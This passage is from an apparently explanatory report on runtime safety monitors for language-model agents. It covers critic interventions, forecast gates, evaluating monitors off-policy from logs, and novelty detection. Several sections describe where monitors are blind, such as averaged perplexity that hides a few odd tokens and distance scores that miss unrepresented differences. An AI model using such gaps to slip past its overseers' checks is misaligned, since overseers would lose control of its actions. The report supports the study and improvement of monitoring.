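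On 1,372 held-out steps, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a random step from a failing run had a 94% chance of getting a higher risk score than a random step from a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The monitor intervened when the estimated probability of failure passed 60%, up to three times per run. The researchers also ran everything with a recalibrated critic, whose overconfident probabilities they had scaled down.

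They then tested three agents on HotPotQA, GAIA and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks that they had not used to train the critic. The table gives success rates in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the original critic and the second is for the recalibrated critic.

| Benchmark and agent | No monitor | Undo | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 / 54.7 | 51.3 / 49.7 |
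| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 | 67.3 / 66.7 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 / 38.5 | 34.7 / 36.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 / 12.2 | 8.9 / 10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 / 27.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 / 16.7 | 12.2 / 14.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 / 6.9 | 8.6 / 7.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 / 15.0 | 15.3 / 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 / 15.8 | 15.3 / 16.5 |

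No intervention improved on the unmonitored agent's performance on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 percentage points on both, while GLM-4.7 lost almost nothing on HotPotQA with the same critic. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed even without intervention, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.8. Only the 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence of the direction of the effect rather than a precise estimate of its size.

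#### The rule for when intervening pays

Whether an intervention helps on balance depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without a monitor. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of those failures that turn into successes when the monitor is on. Let d be the disruption rate, the share of the agent's successes that turn into failures. The change in the success rate is then

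p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly without the monitor. The monitor recovered 7 of the 42 failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, so r was 17% and d was 19%. At those rates, the interventions would have improved accuracy only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time without them. It failed 42% of the time, and the monitor reduced the number of correct answers by four.

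Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating these rates in a pilot of about 50 tasks before turning on a monitor. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent's failure rate of 89% was above that threshold, so the rule predicted a benefit, and the full test on 202 tasks showed a benefit.

The formula just counts gains and losses, so it can hardly be wrong, but rates from a small pilot may not carry over to later runs. The evidence that they do is thinner than the successful prediction suggests. The pilot's percentages fit three passes through the 50 tasks, or 150 runs, with 16 successes. The monitor disrupted 9 of those successes. A disruption rate of 9 in 16 is compatible with true values from about 30% to 80%, which would put the threshold anywhere from 71% to 87%. The pilot also predicted the size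 of the benefit poorly. The unmonitored agent failed 94% of the time in the full test. At that failure rate, the pilot's r and d imply a gain of about eight points, but the actual gains were between one and three.

The counts that Vasudev and colleagues pool over HotPotQA and GAIA also conflict with their success rates for Qwen-3-8B. They list 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, which would mean that the monitor helped, but the agent did worse in every monitored condition on both benchmarks. The success rates in the table are direct measurements and don't depend on those counts, but the researchers' separate values of r and d for each agent are hard to trust.

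Intervening doesn't help an agent that often fails if the agent can't recover. As the recovery rate r approaches zero, the failure rate above which intervening helps approaches 100%. When Qwen-3-8B had to write software fixes in a single attempt, without running the code, it failed 90% of the time. Undoing and retrying lowered its success rate by about two percentage points and a warning made no difference, although with 30 tasks neither effect is distinguishable from zero.

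In all these cases, failure means not completing a task. A safety monitor exists to prevent harm, and its owner may gladly give up several completed tasks to avoid one leak of customer data. If preventing a failure is worth ten times as much as keeping a success, intervening at the ALFWorld rates would be justified whenever more than about 32% of runs fail. The rule still holds with such weights, but someone must still measure d.

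#### Why an accurate critic did damage

AUROC measures how well a critic ranks steps, but a critic that ranks them well can still score most good runs above the threshold. Something like this seems to have happened on HotPotQA. In the pass with 58 correct answers, 78 of the 100 tasks drew three interventions, the maximum. At most 42 of those 78 were tasks the agent would have failed, so at least 36 were tasks it completed when left alone.

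The chains of interventions described earlier could leave an agent with no answer. When asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, Qwen-3-8B answered correctly at once without the monitor, but ran out of steps before answering when the monitor was on. MiniMax-M2.1 was especially prone to this, giving no answer to 3.3% of HotPotQA questions without a monitor and 46.1% with one. This increase accounts for much of its collapse.

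To check how much of the harm came from intervening at the wrong moments, Vasudev and colleagues had a monitor interrupt Qwen-3-8B at random, as often as the critic did. Random interruptions lowered HotPotQA success from 57% to 49%. The critic lowered it to 51%, or 54% with its best threshold, and a version that stayed silent for the first five steps reached 53%. These differences are small for a test of this size. They suggest that the harm from being interrupted outweighed any benefit from the critic's predictions.

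Even perfect predictions would have gained little. If the monitor had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, d would have been zero and the improvement would have been p · r. The researchers estimated this maximum at 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Letting each agent finish the task twice and having a perfect judge pick the better result would have gained between 6.7 and 11 points. Safety monitors often can't use this alternative, because a finished run may already have done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

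Better explanations help some agents and hurt others. When Qwen-3-8B received a short explanation written for its situation instead of a standard warning, its success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it achieved unmonitored. The same change lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 36.7% to 24.7%. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports more encouraging results for agents that had to call tools on ambiguous instructions and tended to make up the missing details. Feedback on the specific problem cut wrongful blocks to 2.9%, less than a third of the rate with a generic objection, and raised task completion to 22.1%. On tasks unlike those in the training data, however, completion stayed near 2% whatever the feedback, because the agent could rarely finish those tasks.

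All of these results can be explained without unfamiliar states, but such states may have contributed, since the critic's AUROC of 0.94 comes from runs without interventions. The ALFWorld tasks were certainly unfamiliar to the critic, and the researchers do not report its AUROC there. The monitor's modest success on ALFWorld is weak evidence that the critic generalised, because when an agent fails 94% of the time, even poorly targeted interruptions can disrupt few successful runs.

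### Forecasts used as advice and as a gate

Zhao and colleagues studied monitors more like SafePred, in which a language model forecasts the consequences of a proposed action. They compared three levels of involvement. At the lowest, the agent had no forecasts. At the middle level, it could ask for a forecast before acting but did not have to follow it. At the highest, the monitor checked every proposed action, including revisions, and blocked any whose predicted risk was too high.

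Four agents were tested on HarnessAudit, a set of office-style workflows with rules about tools, resources and confidential information. The table gives two scores out of 100, the first for following the rules and the second for completing the task.

| Agent | No forecast | Forecast as advice | Forecast as gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
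| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents, but reduced the work they completed by anywhere from zero to more than eight points. It also used about six times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and its owner pays for. Advice had no consistent effect. The agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of runs and nearly always changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of those changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

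The results were less favourable on the household tasks in IS-Bench. The researchers measured the share of tasks that the agent completed with every safety check confirmed. With the gate, this share rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash. It fell by less than two percentage points for the other two agents.

Small differences in these results mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice on IS-Bench, yet its rate of safe completion was 27.5% without forecasts and 22% when advice was available. Unless the presence of the tool distracted it, a gap of 5.5 points can arise by chance. On HarnessAudit, three tests of Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts gave safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. The gate's gains of eight points for Qwen3.5-27B and ten for GLM-5.3-Flash are much larger than that two-point spread. Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of less than three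 points is doubtful.

#### What a test on recorded runs leaves out

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, on recorded runs. They gave the forecaster a run up to some step, plus the next action, and asked whether a particular later action would be risky. That action was up to five steps further on in HarnessAudit and up to two in IS-Bench. For several models, the share of risky actions they caught dropped sharply beyond the immediate action, even where overall accuracy held up. The decline varied, and some models recovered a little at longer range.

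The test scores each forecast against what happened next in the recording. This is a reasonable standard for an agent that nobody interrupts, but it cannot score forecasts in states that the agent reaches only through an intervention. If a monitor had refused the recorded action, the agent would have done something else, and the recording has no label for that. A model with a perfect score could therefore still be very poor at predicting what an agent does after a refusal. The test could also understate a model's ability, because some of the errors at longer range may be forecasts of real risks that did not materialise in the one recorded continuation.

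#### Corrupted forecasts and perfect ones

In a further experiment, with Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, the researchers kept the gate but replaced the explanation of each forecast risk with irrelevant text. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and the completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers conclude that safety gains can persist without meaningful predictions.

This conclusion needs qualifying because four of the five kinds of damage left the forecast's yes-or-no judgement of risk intact. They only removed the explanation or replaced it with irrelevant text, filler or garbled text. The gate could still block the same sorts of action, but the agent no longer received the reasons. The result shows that Qwen3.5-27B did not need the explanation to behave more safely, though it did need it to get its work done. Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse on both safety and task completion with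 three of these kinds of damage.

The remaining kind reversed the judgement, so the gate blocked actions forecast to be safe and allowed those forecast to be risky. Qwen3.5-27B then scored 90.1 for safety and 13.7 for completion, and Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Most actions in these workflows are harmless, so a reversed gate stops nearly everything, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A safety score alone therefore can't show that a monitor's predictions are accurate.

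In the most informative comparison, the researchers replaced the forecasts with actual results. Before each action, they ran it in a separate copy of the environment and gave the gate the outcome. The copy started from the agent's current situation, including any situation that earlier blocks had led to, so a lack of training data could hardly mislead the monitor about the immediate step. If bad forecasts of immediate consequences in unfamiliar states had caused most of the remaining violations, safety should have improved a good deal. It improved by ten points for Gemini-3.7-Flash and stayed about the same for Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Trial runs of single actions do not reveal harm that builds up over several steps, and they catch only what the safety checks look for, so errors in predicting these other harms may still explain the remaining violations.

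In one of Zhao and colleagues' traces, a risk estimate went wrong after an intervention. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the pouring and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch, so it proposed pouring again. The strip was still live and beside the mug, but this time the forecasting model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. Its stated grounds were that pouring was the point of the task and that care would keep the hazard manageable. The agent poured and failed the safety check.

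A refused action followed by a failed precaution may well have been an unusual history for the forecasting model, but nobody measured whether it was. A second attempt also created another opportunity for an estimate to be too low, which could happen even in a familiar state.

### What each experiment measured

The table sets the experiments against the four things that a test of a working monitor could establish.

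| Experiment | Different states | Unfamiliar to the risk model | Wrong estimates in those states | Spoiled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, *Road Runner* | Seen on video | Presumed | Measured, as deaths the Blocker let through | No loss of reward seen |
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Mapped in one run | Not measured, though the paths were mostly well-sampled ones | Measured only as an average over all states | Temporary falls in reward after some updates |
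| Pronovost and colleagues | Seen in example flights | No learned risk model | No learned risk model | Measured, as landers that never landed |
| Vasudev and colleagues | Seen in example runs | Not measured | Not measured | Measured by comparing the same tasks with and without the monitor |
| Zhao and colleagues | Seen in example runs | Not measured | One trace | Measured as lower completion scores |

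In the robot experiments, filters pushed an arm away from the paths in its demonstrations. Like some of the other experiments, these experiments measured changed states and spoiled runs but did not test a learned risk model.

The missing measurement would not be hard to make. For each step after an intervention, a researcher needs the risk model's estimate, the eventual outcome, and a measure of how many similar states the training data contain. If the estimates are less accurate after interventions, and least accurate where similar states are fewest, lack of data is a plausible cause. If they are just as inaccurate in states that are common in the training data, the cause is more likely to be the labels, the threshold or the model itself.

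Vasudev and colleagues' monitored runs already contain most of the data needed to test whether the critic gets worse after it intervenes. Each run has a critic score at every step and a known outcome, so the critic's AUROC could be computed separately for steps before and after the first intervention. A drop would not prove that unfamiliar states were the cause, since runs that draw an intervention are already harder to judge. Separating the two explanations would require choosing some interventions at random. An unchanged AUROC would be more informative, because it would mean that the critic still ranked runs correctly after interrupting them and that the damage on HotPotQA came from the interruptions and the threshold.

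## Checking from logs whether the monitored agent's states are covered

Before a monitor goes live, its builder can replay the logs through it. The monitor scores each recorded action without changing anything, which shows which runs it would have interrupted and at which step it would first have done so. The log doesn't show how the monitored run would have continued after that step.

In the office example, the monitor would have interrupted the 3,997 runs out of 10,000 that attached the customer file. Of the other 6,003 runs, 60 failed. With the monitor on, the number of failures would therefore be between 60, if every interrupted run then went well, and 4,057, if every one failed. Without the monitor, 1,259 runs failed. To narrow the range, the builder has to assume something about what the agent does after a refusal, and then check how much data the logs hold on that behaviour.

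This is a case of *off-policy evaluation*, estimating how one policy would perform from data collected under another. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022; published in *Statistical Science*, August 2026) covers the main methods and the conditions they need.

### Reweighting the logged runs

*Importance sampling* counts each logged run more heavily if the new policy would produce it more often, and less heavily if it would produce it less often. Let yᵢ be 1 if logged run i failed and 0 if not. Let wᵢ be the probability of that run under the monitored policy divided by its probability under the logged one. The estimated failure rate over n runs is

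(1/n) · Σ wᵢ · yᵢ.

Each run in the office example has one choice that matters, so its weight is the new share of its route divided by the old share. If three quarters of the refused runs switch to a shared link (route C) and the rest to the summary (route A), A's share rises from 60% to 70%, and each run on A gets a weight of about 1.17. Runs on B, the blocked route, get a weight of zero. C's share rises from 0.03% to 30%, so each of its three runs gets a weight of about 1,000. The 60 failures on A count as 70, which reproduces the earlier forecast.

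The method requires *positivity*, also called overlap, which means that in each state, the old policy must have had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. Dropping route B doesn't violate this condition, because the new policy doesn't have to keep every action the old one took. Route C barely meets it. Tamano (2025) points out in *DOLCE* that real systems often violate positivity because the policies that produce logs follow fixed eligibility or safety rules. If a rule has always stopped an office agent from sharing links, its logs contain nothing about what happens when it shares one.

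The average weight gives some warning of this, because it should be about 1. If the logged policy never used C, the average would be 0.70, and the shortfall of 0.30 would be the share of monitored runs for which the logs have no data. A common variant, *self-normalised* importance sampling, divides by the total weight instead of by n. This makes the estimate less variable but hides the shortfall. With C missing from the logs, it would apply route A's 1% failure rate to every run and forecast 100 failures.

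### How many runs the forecast rests on

The *effective sample size* is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n, the number of logged runs, when all the weights are equal, and it shrinks as a few runs carry more of the total weight. In the office example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 3.01 million, so the effective sample size is about 33. Although the logs contain 10,000 runs, the forecast is only about as reliable as one from 33 runs of the monitored agent.

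Route C had no failures in three runs. If its true risk were r, the probability of three harmless runs would be (1 − r)³, which falls to 5% when r is about 63%. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on C's risk is therefore about 63%. The table shows what this bound implies under each assumption about the refused runs, taking A's risk as 1%.

| What the refused runs do | Weight of a run on C | Effective sample size | Failures if C's risk is 0% to 63% |
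|---|---|---|---|
| Split in proportion to A and C | 1.7 | 6,003 | 100 to 103 |
| Split equally | 667 | 74 | 80 to 1,344 |
| Three quarters choose C | 1,000 | 33 | 70 to 1,965 |
| All choose C | 1,333 | 19 | 60 to 2,586 |

The logs are enough to show that the monitor prevents most failures under the proportional split, but under the other three splits they do not even show that it helps. When three quarters choose C, the break-even risk is about 40%, and at that risk there would still be a 22% chance of seeing three harmless runs.

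Six harmless runs on C would settle the sign of the effect by bringing the upper bound down to 39%, just below break-even. Showing that C is as safe as A would take about 300 harmless runs.

A routine confidence interval would not show this problem. The usual formula estimates uncertainty from the spread of the weighted outcomes, and the three runs on C have weighted outcomes of zero, despite their huge weights, because none of them failed. The formula gives an interval of about 52 to 88 failures, but if one of those three runs had failed, the forecast would have been about 1,070 instead of 70.

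Analysts often cap large weights to keep single runs from dominating. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses a cap of 50, which affected at most 0.29% of its data. In the office example, the same cap would affect only three logged runs (0.03%), but those runs represent 30% of what the monitored agent does. Capping would raise the effective sample size from 33 to about 3,260 without adding any information about C. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) shows that capping works well when extreme ratios are rare enough for the bias to stay small. A builder who uses a cap should also report the effective sample size before capping.

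All of these figures hold only if C is as risky after a refusal as it was in the logs, which is doubtful. The three logged agents may have shared links because their files were harmless, while an agent that has just been refused is holding a customer file. Uehara and colleagues list the relevant condition as *unconfoundedness*: once the recorded state is known, the choice of action must give no further information about what the outcome would have been. If the logs record what kind of file each agent had, the builder can compare agents with the same kind of file. Otherwise, even the 63% is not a safe upper bound.

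### From runs to states

A risk model makes its estimates state by state, so its builder also needs to know which states become more common. The *coverage ratio* of a state s is

ω(s) = d′(s) / d(s),

where d(s) is how often the state occurs in the logs and d′(s) is how often it occurs under the monitored policy. Let e(s) be the size of the risk model's error in that state, and let M be the largest coverage ratio. Then

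Σ d′(s) · e(s) = Σ d(s) · ω(s) · e(s) ≤ M · Σ d(s) · e(s).

If the true risk in each state stays the same and no state becomes more than three times as common, the model's average error can at most triple. In the office example, the largest such factor, M, is about 1,000. If C's true risk is 40% and the model estimates zero, that mistake adds 12 percentage points to the average error under the monitored policy but only 0.012 points on the logs, which is too little for any test on held-out logs to detect.

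The bound based on M can be too pessimistic, because one very rare state may have a huge ratio. An alternative bound multiplies the model's root-mean-square error on the logs by the square root of the average of ω². That average is roughly n divided by the effective sample size. In the office example the average is about 300, so the multiplier is about 17.

Sometimes M has no limit. In Mehrabi and Wager's example of a queue, if the new policy makes customers arrive faster, long queues become more common, and the ratio keeps growing with the length of the queue. The same happens in the task with many stages. Cutting the failure rate from 50% to 10% per stage multiplies the ratio by 1.8 with each stage passed, so it reaches 19 at stage six and 357 at stage eleven.

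#### Why long runs are harder

The weight of a whole run is the product, over its steps, of each action's probability under the monitored policy divided by its probability under the logged one. If a monitor refuses 10% of an agent's proposals at every step and silently redraws, this ratio is 1/0.9 for a permitted action and 0 for a refused one. A logged run therefore has nonzero weight only if it contains no action the monitor would refuse. Only 0.5% of 50-step runs meet that condition, so out of 10,000 logged runs, about 52 can be used to estimate what the monitored agent does.

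Uehara and colleagues explain that the error of such estimates grows exponentially with the length of the run unless the problem has more structure. It helps most if the state contains everything relevant to the future. An analyst can then pool all the runs that reach the same state, however they got there, and use coverage ratios instead of products. To calculate a state's ratio, the analyst takes each logged step leading into it, multiplies the previous state's ratio by the ratio for the action taken, and averages the results. If the coverage ratios stay bounded, the error grows only polynomially.

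This remedy fails when the state is the whole history, as it is, strictly speaking, for a language-model agent. Different paths then never lead to the same state, so there are no paths to pool, and the coverage ratio is again the product of all the step ratios.

### Bounds for states missing from the logs

When overlap fails, one can still calculate a range for the new policy's performance. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) splits that performance into a part that can be estimated from the logs and a part that can't, and puts upper and lower limits on the second part. With no further assumptions, the lower limit assumes that none of the uncovered runs fail, and the upper limit assumes that all of them do. If C were missing from the logs and three quarters of the refused runs went there, the total number of failures would be between 70 and about 3,070.

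That range is too wide to settle the comparison, but worst-case bounds can settle it when few runs leave the logged states. If runs that stay in logged states fail 1% of the time, the office monitor is certain to do better as long as fewer than about 12% of all runs (29% of refused runs) take unlogged routes, even if every run on those routes fails.

Narrower bounds need an assumption that similar states have similar risks. Khan and colleagues suppose that, for a given action, the expected outcomes in two situations differ by at most L times the distance between them. An unlogged state's risk can then be no higher than

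the smallest value of (estimated risk + L · distance) over all logged states,

and no lower than the largest value of (estimated risk − L · distance). Since this is a formula, the builder only has to compute distances.

To see how much depends on L, suppose the logs have no shared links to customer files but many to ordinary documents, and 2% of those links led to a failure. Suppose also that the two situations are 0.2 apart by the builder's measure.

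| Assumed L | Highest risk on C | Highest total of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 430 |
| 1 | 22% | 730 |
| 2 | 42% | 1,330 |
| 5 | 100% | 3,070 |

The unmonitored agent had 1,259 failures, so the monitor is sure to help if L is below about 1.9. Above that, we can't tell from the bounds whether it helps.

The logs can show that an assumed L is too small if risks among the logged states change faster than L allows. Khan and colleagues demonstrate this on a standard classification data set, after removing every action with a probability below 5% from the logging policy. With samples of 10,000 and L set to 3 or more, their intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, at least 97% of the time. With L at 2, this fell below 10%, mostly because the fitted outcomes violated the assumption and there was no valid interval to report. But no amount of logged data can confirm that L also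 holds where the logs are empty. For example, the risk of a shared link may jump when the link is to a customer file.

A safe choice of L can also be useless. With L at 5 in that experiment, the risk of one case put no limit on the risk of another that differed from it by 0.2 in a single feature. Using many features also loosens the link between more data and better bounds, because the method has to learn the risks in the logged region first, and the mean squared error of the bounds shrinks only as n to the power −2/(d + 2), where d is the number of features. With the eight features in that data set, halving this error takes about 32 times as much data. A builder is therefore better off with a few features that plausibly drive the risk, such as who receives the file and whether it is confidential, than with the hundreds of numbers in a text embedding.

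### What changes with language-model agents

#### Unknown action probabilities

Importance sampling divides by the probability that the logged agent would take each action. This probability is often unknown. The logs may mix several models, prompts and settings, and Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) note in *OTROPE* that commercial interfaces often do not reveal the probabilities of a model's responses.

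A monitor's builder is better placed than someone comparing two different models, because the agent is the same with and without the monitor. By the formula for the monitored policy, a permitted action's ratio is

1 + w(s) · μ(a | s) / π(a | s),

where w(s) is the total probability of refused actions and μ is the fallback. Wherever the monitor refuses nothing, the ratio is exactly 1, and the agent's own probabilities cancel out. If the monitor silently redraws, the ratio is 1/(1 − w(s)). The builder can estimate w(s) by asking the agent for a hundred proposals in the same state and counting how many the monitor refuses. This works only while the agent is still available in the version that produced the logs. It also fails for an agent that always picks its most likely action, since asking again gives the same proposal.

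With other fallbacks, the builder has to estimate the probabilities, and errors in those estimates carry over into the weights. The health-coaching evaluation trained classifiers to predict which tool and style the logged system would choose, with an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for styles. The evaluation treats each turn separately and is not presented as an unbiased estimate of long-run performance.

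The logs should also record both the action that the agent proposed and the one that took effect. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, describe a household agent that wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there. The logging software could not match this to a valid command and sent the agent to a cabinet instead. What happened next resulted from going to the cabinet, so a model that paired it with the command the agent wrote would learn something false. A monitor that replaces one action with another can cause the same error.

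#### Histories that never repeat

Uninterrupted runs contain no refusals, so if the state is the full history, positivity fails completely after the first refusal and every coverage ratio is infinite. To get a finite ratio, the builder has to describe states by a summary that leaves out the refusal. This assumes that the refusal doesn't matter once the summary is known.

A coarser summary can make coverage look better but never worse, because merging states averages their coverage ratios, so the largest ratio either falls or stays the same. A summary with only one state has a ratio of 1 whatever the agent does. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence of coverage unless there is separate evidence that the summary keeps what affects risk.

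Some of that evidence can come from the logs. Uehara and colleagues note that researchers can test whether the past still matters once the present state is known. For an office agent, the builder might take runs with the same summary and compare those that had a failed tool call a few steps earlier with those that did not. Failed calls are probably the nearest thing in ordinary logs to a refusal. If they change what the agent does next, a refusal may well change it too. Finding no change would be weaker evidence that refusals have no effect, because an agent may treat a refusal differently from a technical fault.

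One can also weight logged examples by how much they resemble the new ones, instead of merging states. Xiang and colleagues turn each prompt and response into a vector and choose weights that bring the old model's responses, as a group, as close as possible to the new model's. They then use the weighted examples, which people have graded, to correct an automatic grader. In a simulation with a large shift between old and new data, their weights gave the smallest errors. Nearly all the ordinary importance weights were close to zero, so the correction based on them almost disappeared.

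This avoids response probabilities, but it covers single responses rather than runs of many steps. It also needs a sample of what the new policy produces, which is easy to collect for a chatbot but requires running a monitored agent with the monitor on, at least in a sandbox. Relying on resemblance is also risky. Liu and colleagues point out that two observations may differ only by a negation, and so have similar vectors, yet lead to entirely different results.

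### Simulating the agent from its logs

Liu and colleagues instead learn a simulator from the logs and run the new agent inside it. Their world model, ADWM, works with compressed representations of what the agent observes. The agent picks an action, the model generates the next observation, and this repeats until the model predicts that the run is over. The model generates each observation as a whole, by gradually removing noise, rather than word by word, so an early wrong word can't lead to errors in the rest. It also steers each observation towards futures in which the new agent's actions would be likely.

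For each test, they trained the model on 256 to 744 logged runs from other agents. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, ALFWorld, the online-shopping simulation WebShop and simulated science tasks. To get agents of varying quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They then checked whether ADWM put the five versions in the right order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ordering and −1 for a reversed ordering.

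The correlation averaged 0.82 over six comparisons and was never below 0.67. Standard importance sampling averaged −0.61 and its self-normalised version 0.48, although both used action probabilities that a real evaluator would often lack. The likelihood ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One estimator that combines such ratios with a learned model of outcomes produced values as large as 6 × 10²⁰ for a score that cannot exceed 1.

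ADWM clearly ranks agents better than these alternatives, but a monitor's builder also needs to know whether the monitor's failure rate is acceptable. ADWM's estimates are too inaccurate to show that. As the share of random actions rose from none to all, one ALFWorld agent's true success rate fell from 25% to zero, while ADWM's estimate fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. The rankings are also less reliable than the average suggests. Most comparisons ranked only five versions, and for that ALFWorld agent the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across five random seeds. Versions that differ in how randomly they act are also easier to rank than an agent with and without a monitor, which may differ by only a few percentage points.

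ADWM's main limitation for unfamiliar states is that it stays close to its logs by design. Liu and colleagues do not know the logging agents' action probabilities, so they leave them out of the calculation, which keeps the simulated runs near the logged ones. They write that their experiments do not cover agents whose behaviour lies fully outside the logs. If a simulator is trained only on uninterrupted runs, its training data contain no refusals. It will still generate an observation after a refusal, probably one much like those in the logs, so the simulated run will look more familiar than the real one would.

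The simulator's test scores would not expose the problem either. Liu and colleagues compared versions of the model and found no consistent relationship between its prediction errors on held-out logs and the accuracy of its evaluations. They suggest using ADWM to rank candidates offline, then testing the best ones in a small number of real runs. For a monitor, those runs would have to include refusals, ideally some issued at random, because only refusals can supply the overlap that the logs lack.

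## Detecting an unfamiliar state while the agent is running

Logs cannot cover every state that a monitored agent will reach, so the monitor also needs a way to recognise an unfamiliar state when the agent reaches one. The risk model's output doesn't show whether a state is unfamiliar, because the model returns a number for every input. A *novelty detector* separately scores how much an input differs from the training data. For symbolic states, it can use the number of recorded visits, if the monitor keeps the counts. A language-model agent's full history almost never repeats, so its count is nearly always zero, and the detector has to measure how similar the history is to those in the training data instead.

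### Novelty scores

#### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. The *perplexity* of a text with N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

which is high when the model finds the text surprising. To turn this into a novelty score, a builder trains a language model on the logs and measures the perplexity of each new run.

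Because perplexity is an average, a few strange tokens barely affect it. Suppose a run has 500 tokens with an average surprise (−log p) of 1, so its perplexity is 2.72. If the agent calls the wrong tool and five of those tokens have a surprise of 10 instead, the perplexity rises only to 2.97, which could easily be within the normal range. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked an assistant to order a pizza, the assistant called a mortgage calculator, and very few of the tokens had high perplexity.

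Another problem is that an input's probability under the training distribution doesn't determine whether it came from a different distribution, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. That also depends on the input's probability under the other distribution, which nobody knows in advance. In their example, familiar data are centred on 0 and unfamiliar data on 2, with the same spread. The best model of the familiar data is centred on 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although unfamiliar data rarely fall near −2. A badly wrong model centred far to the left detects the unfamiliar data better. Improving a language model's fit to the logs may therefore not make it better at detecting novelty.

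#### Mahalanobis distance

A neural network turns each input into a vector of internal activations, h(x). The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far this vector is from the average training vector m, allowing for how the training vectors usually vary:

D²(x) = (h(x) − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − m),

where S is the covariance matrix of the training vectors. With a single activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

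The matrix S matters because activations tend to vary together. Suppose an office agent's vector had two numbers, one that rises with the files it reads and one that rises with the emails it sends, with a correlation of 0.9 in the logs. A run two standard deviations above average on both has a D² of about 4. A run two standard deviations above average on files and two below on emails has a D² of 80, although each number is just as far from its average as before.

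The distance can only reflect differences that the network represents. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs and it gave them similar vectors. Similarly, a network trained to judge the wording of emails may not represent who can open a shared link.

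Irrelevant activations also make detection harder. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and directions that suited one set of unfamiliar images did worse on others.

#### Disagreement within an ensemble

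A builder can also train several models on resampled versions of the logs and measure how much their predictions differ. With M models that each predict the next state, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, score disagreement as

(1/M) · Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²,

where ŝₘ is model m's prediction and s̄ is the average prediction. Where the logs are dense, the models should agree. Elsewhere they have to extrapolate, and the hope is that they do so differently.

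The classifiers in an ensemble may all extrapolate in the same way. Feng and colleagues trained five safety classifiers and used the highest of their five scores. This did slightly worse than a single classifier because the five outputs were highly correlated. More training data can make the problem worse. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the classifier became more certain of its parameters as the training set grew, and its uncertainty became less useful for recognising new classes. It was more certain about which familiar label to choose, even though none of those labels was right for a new class.

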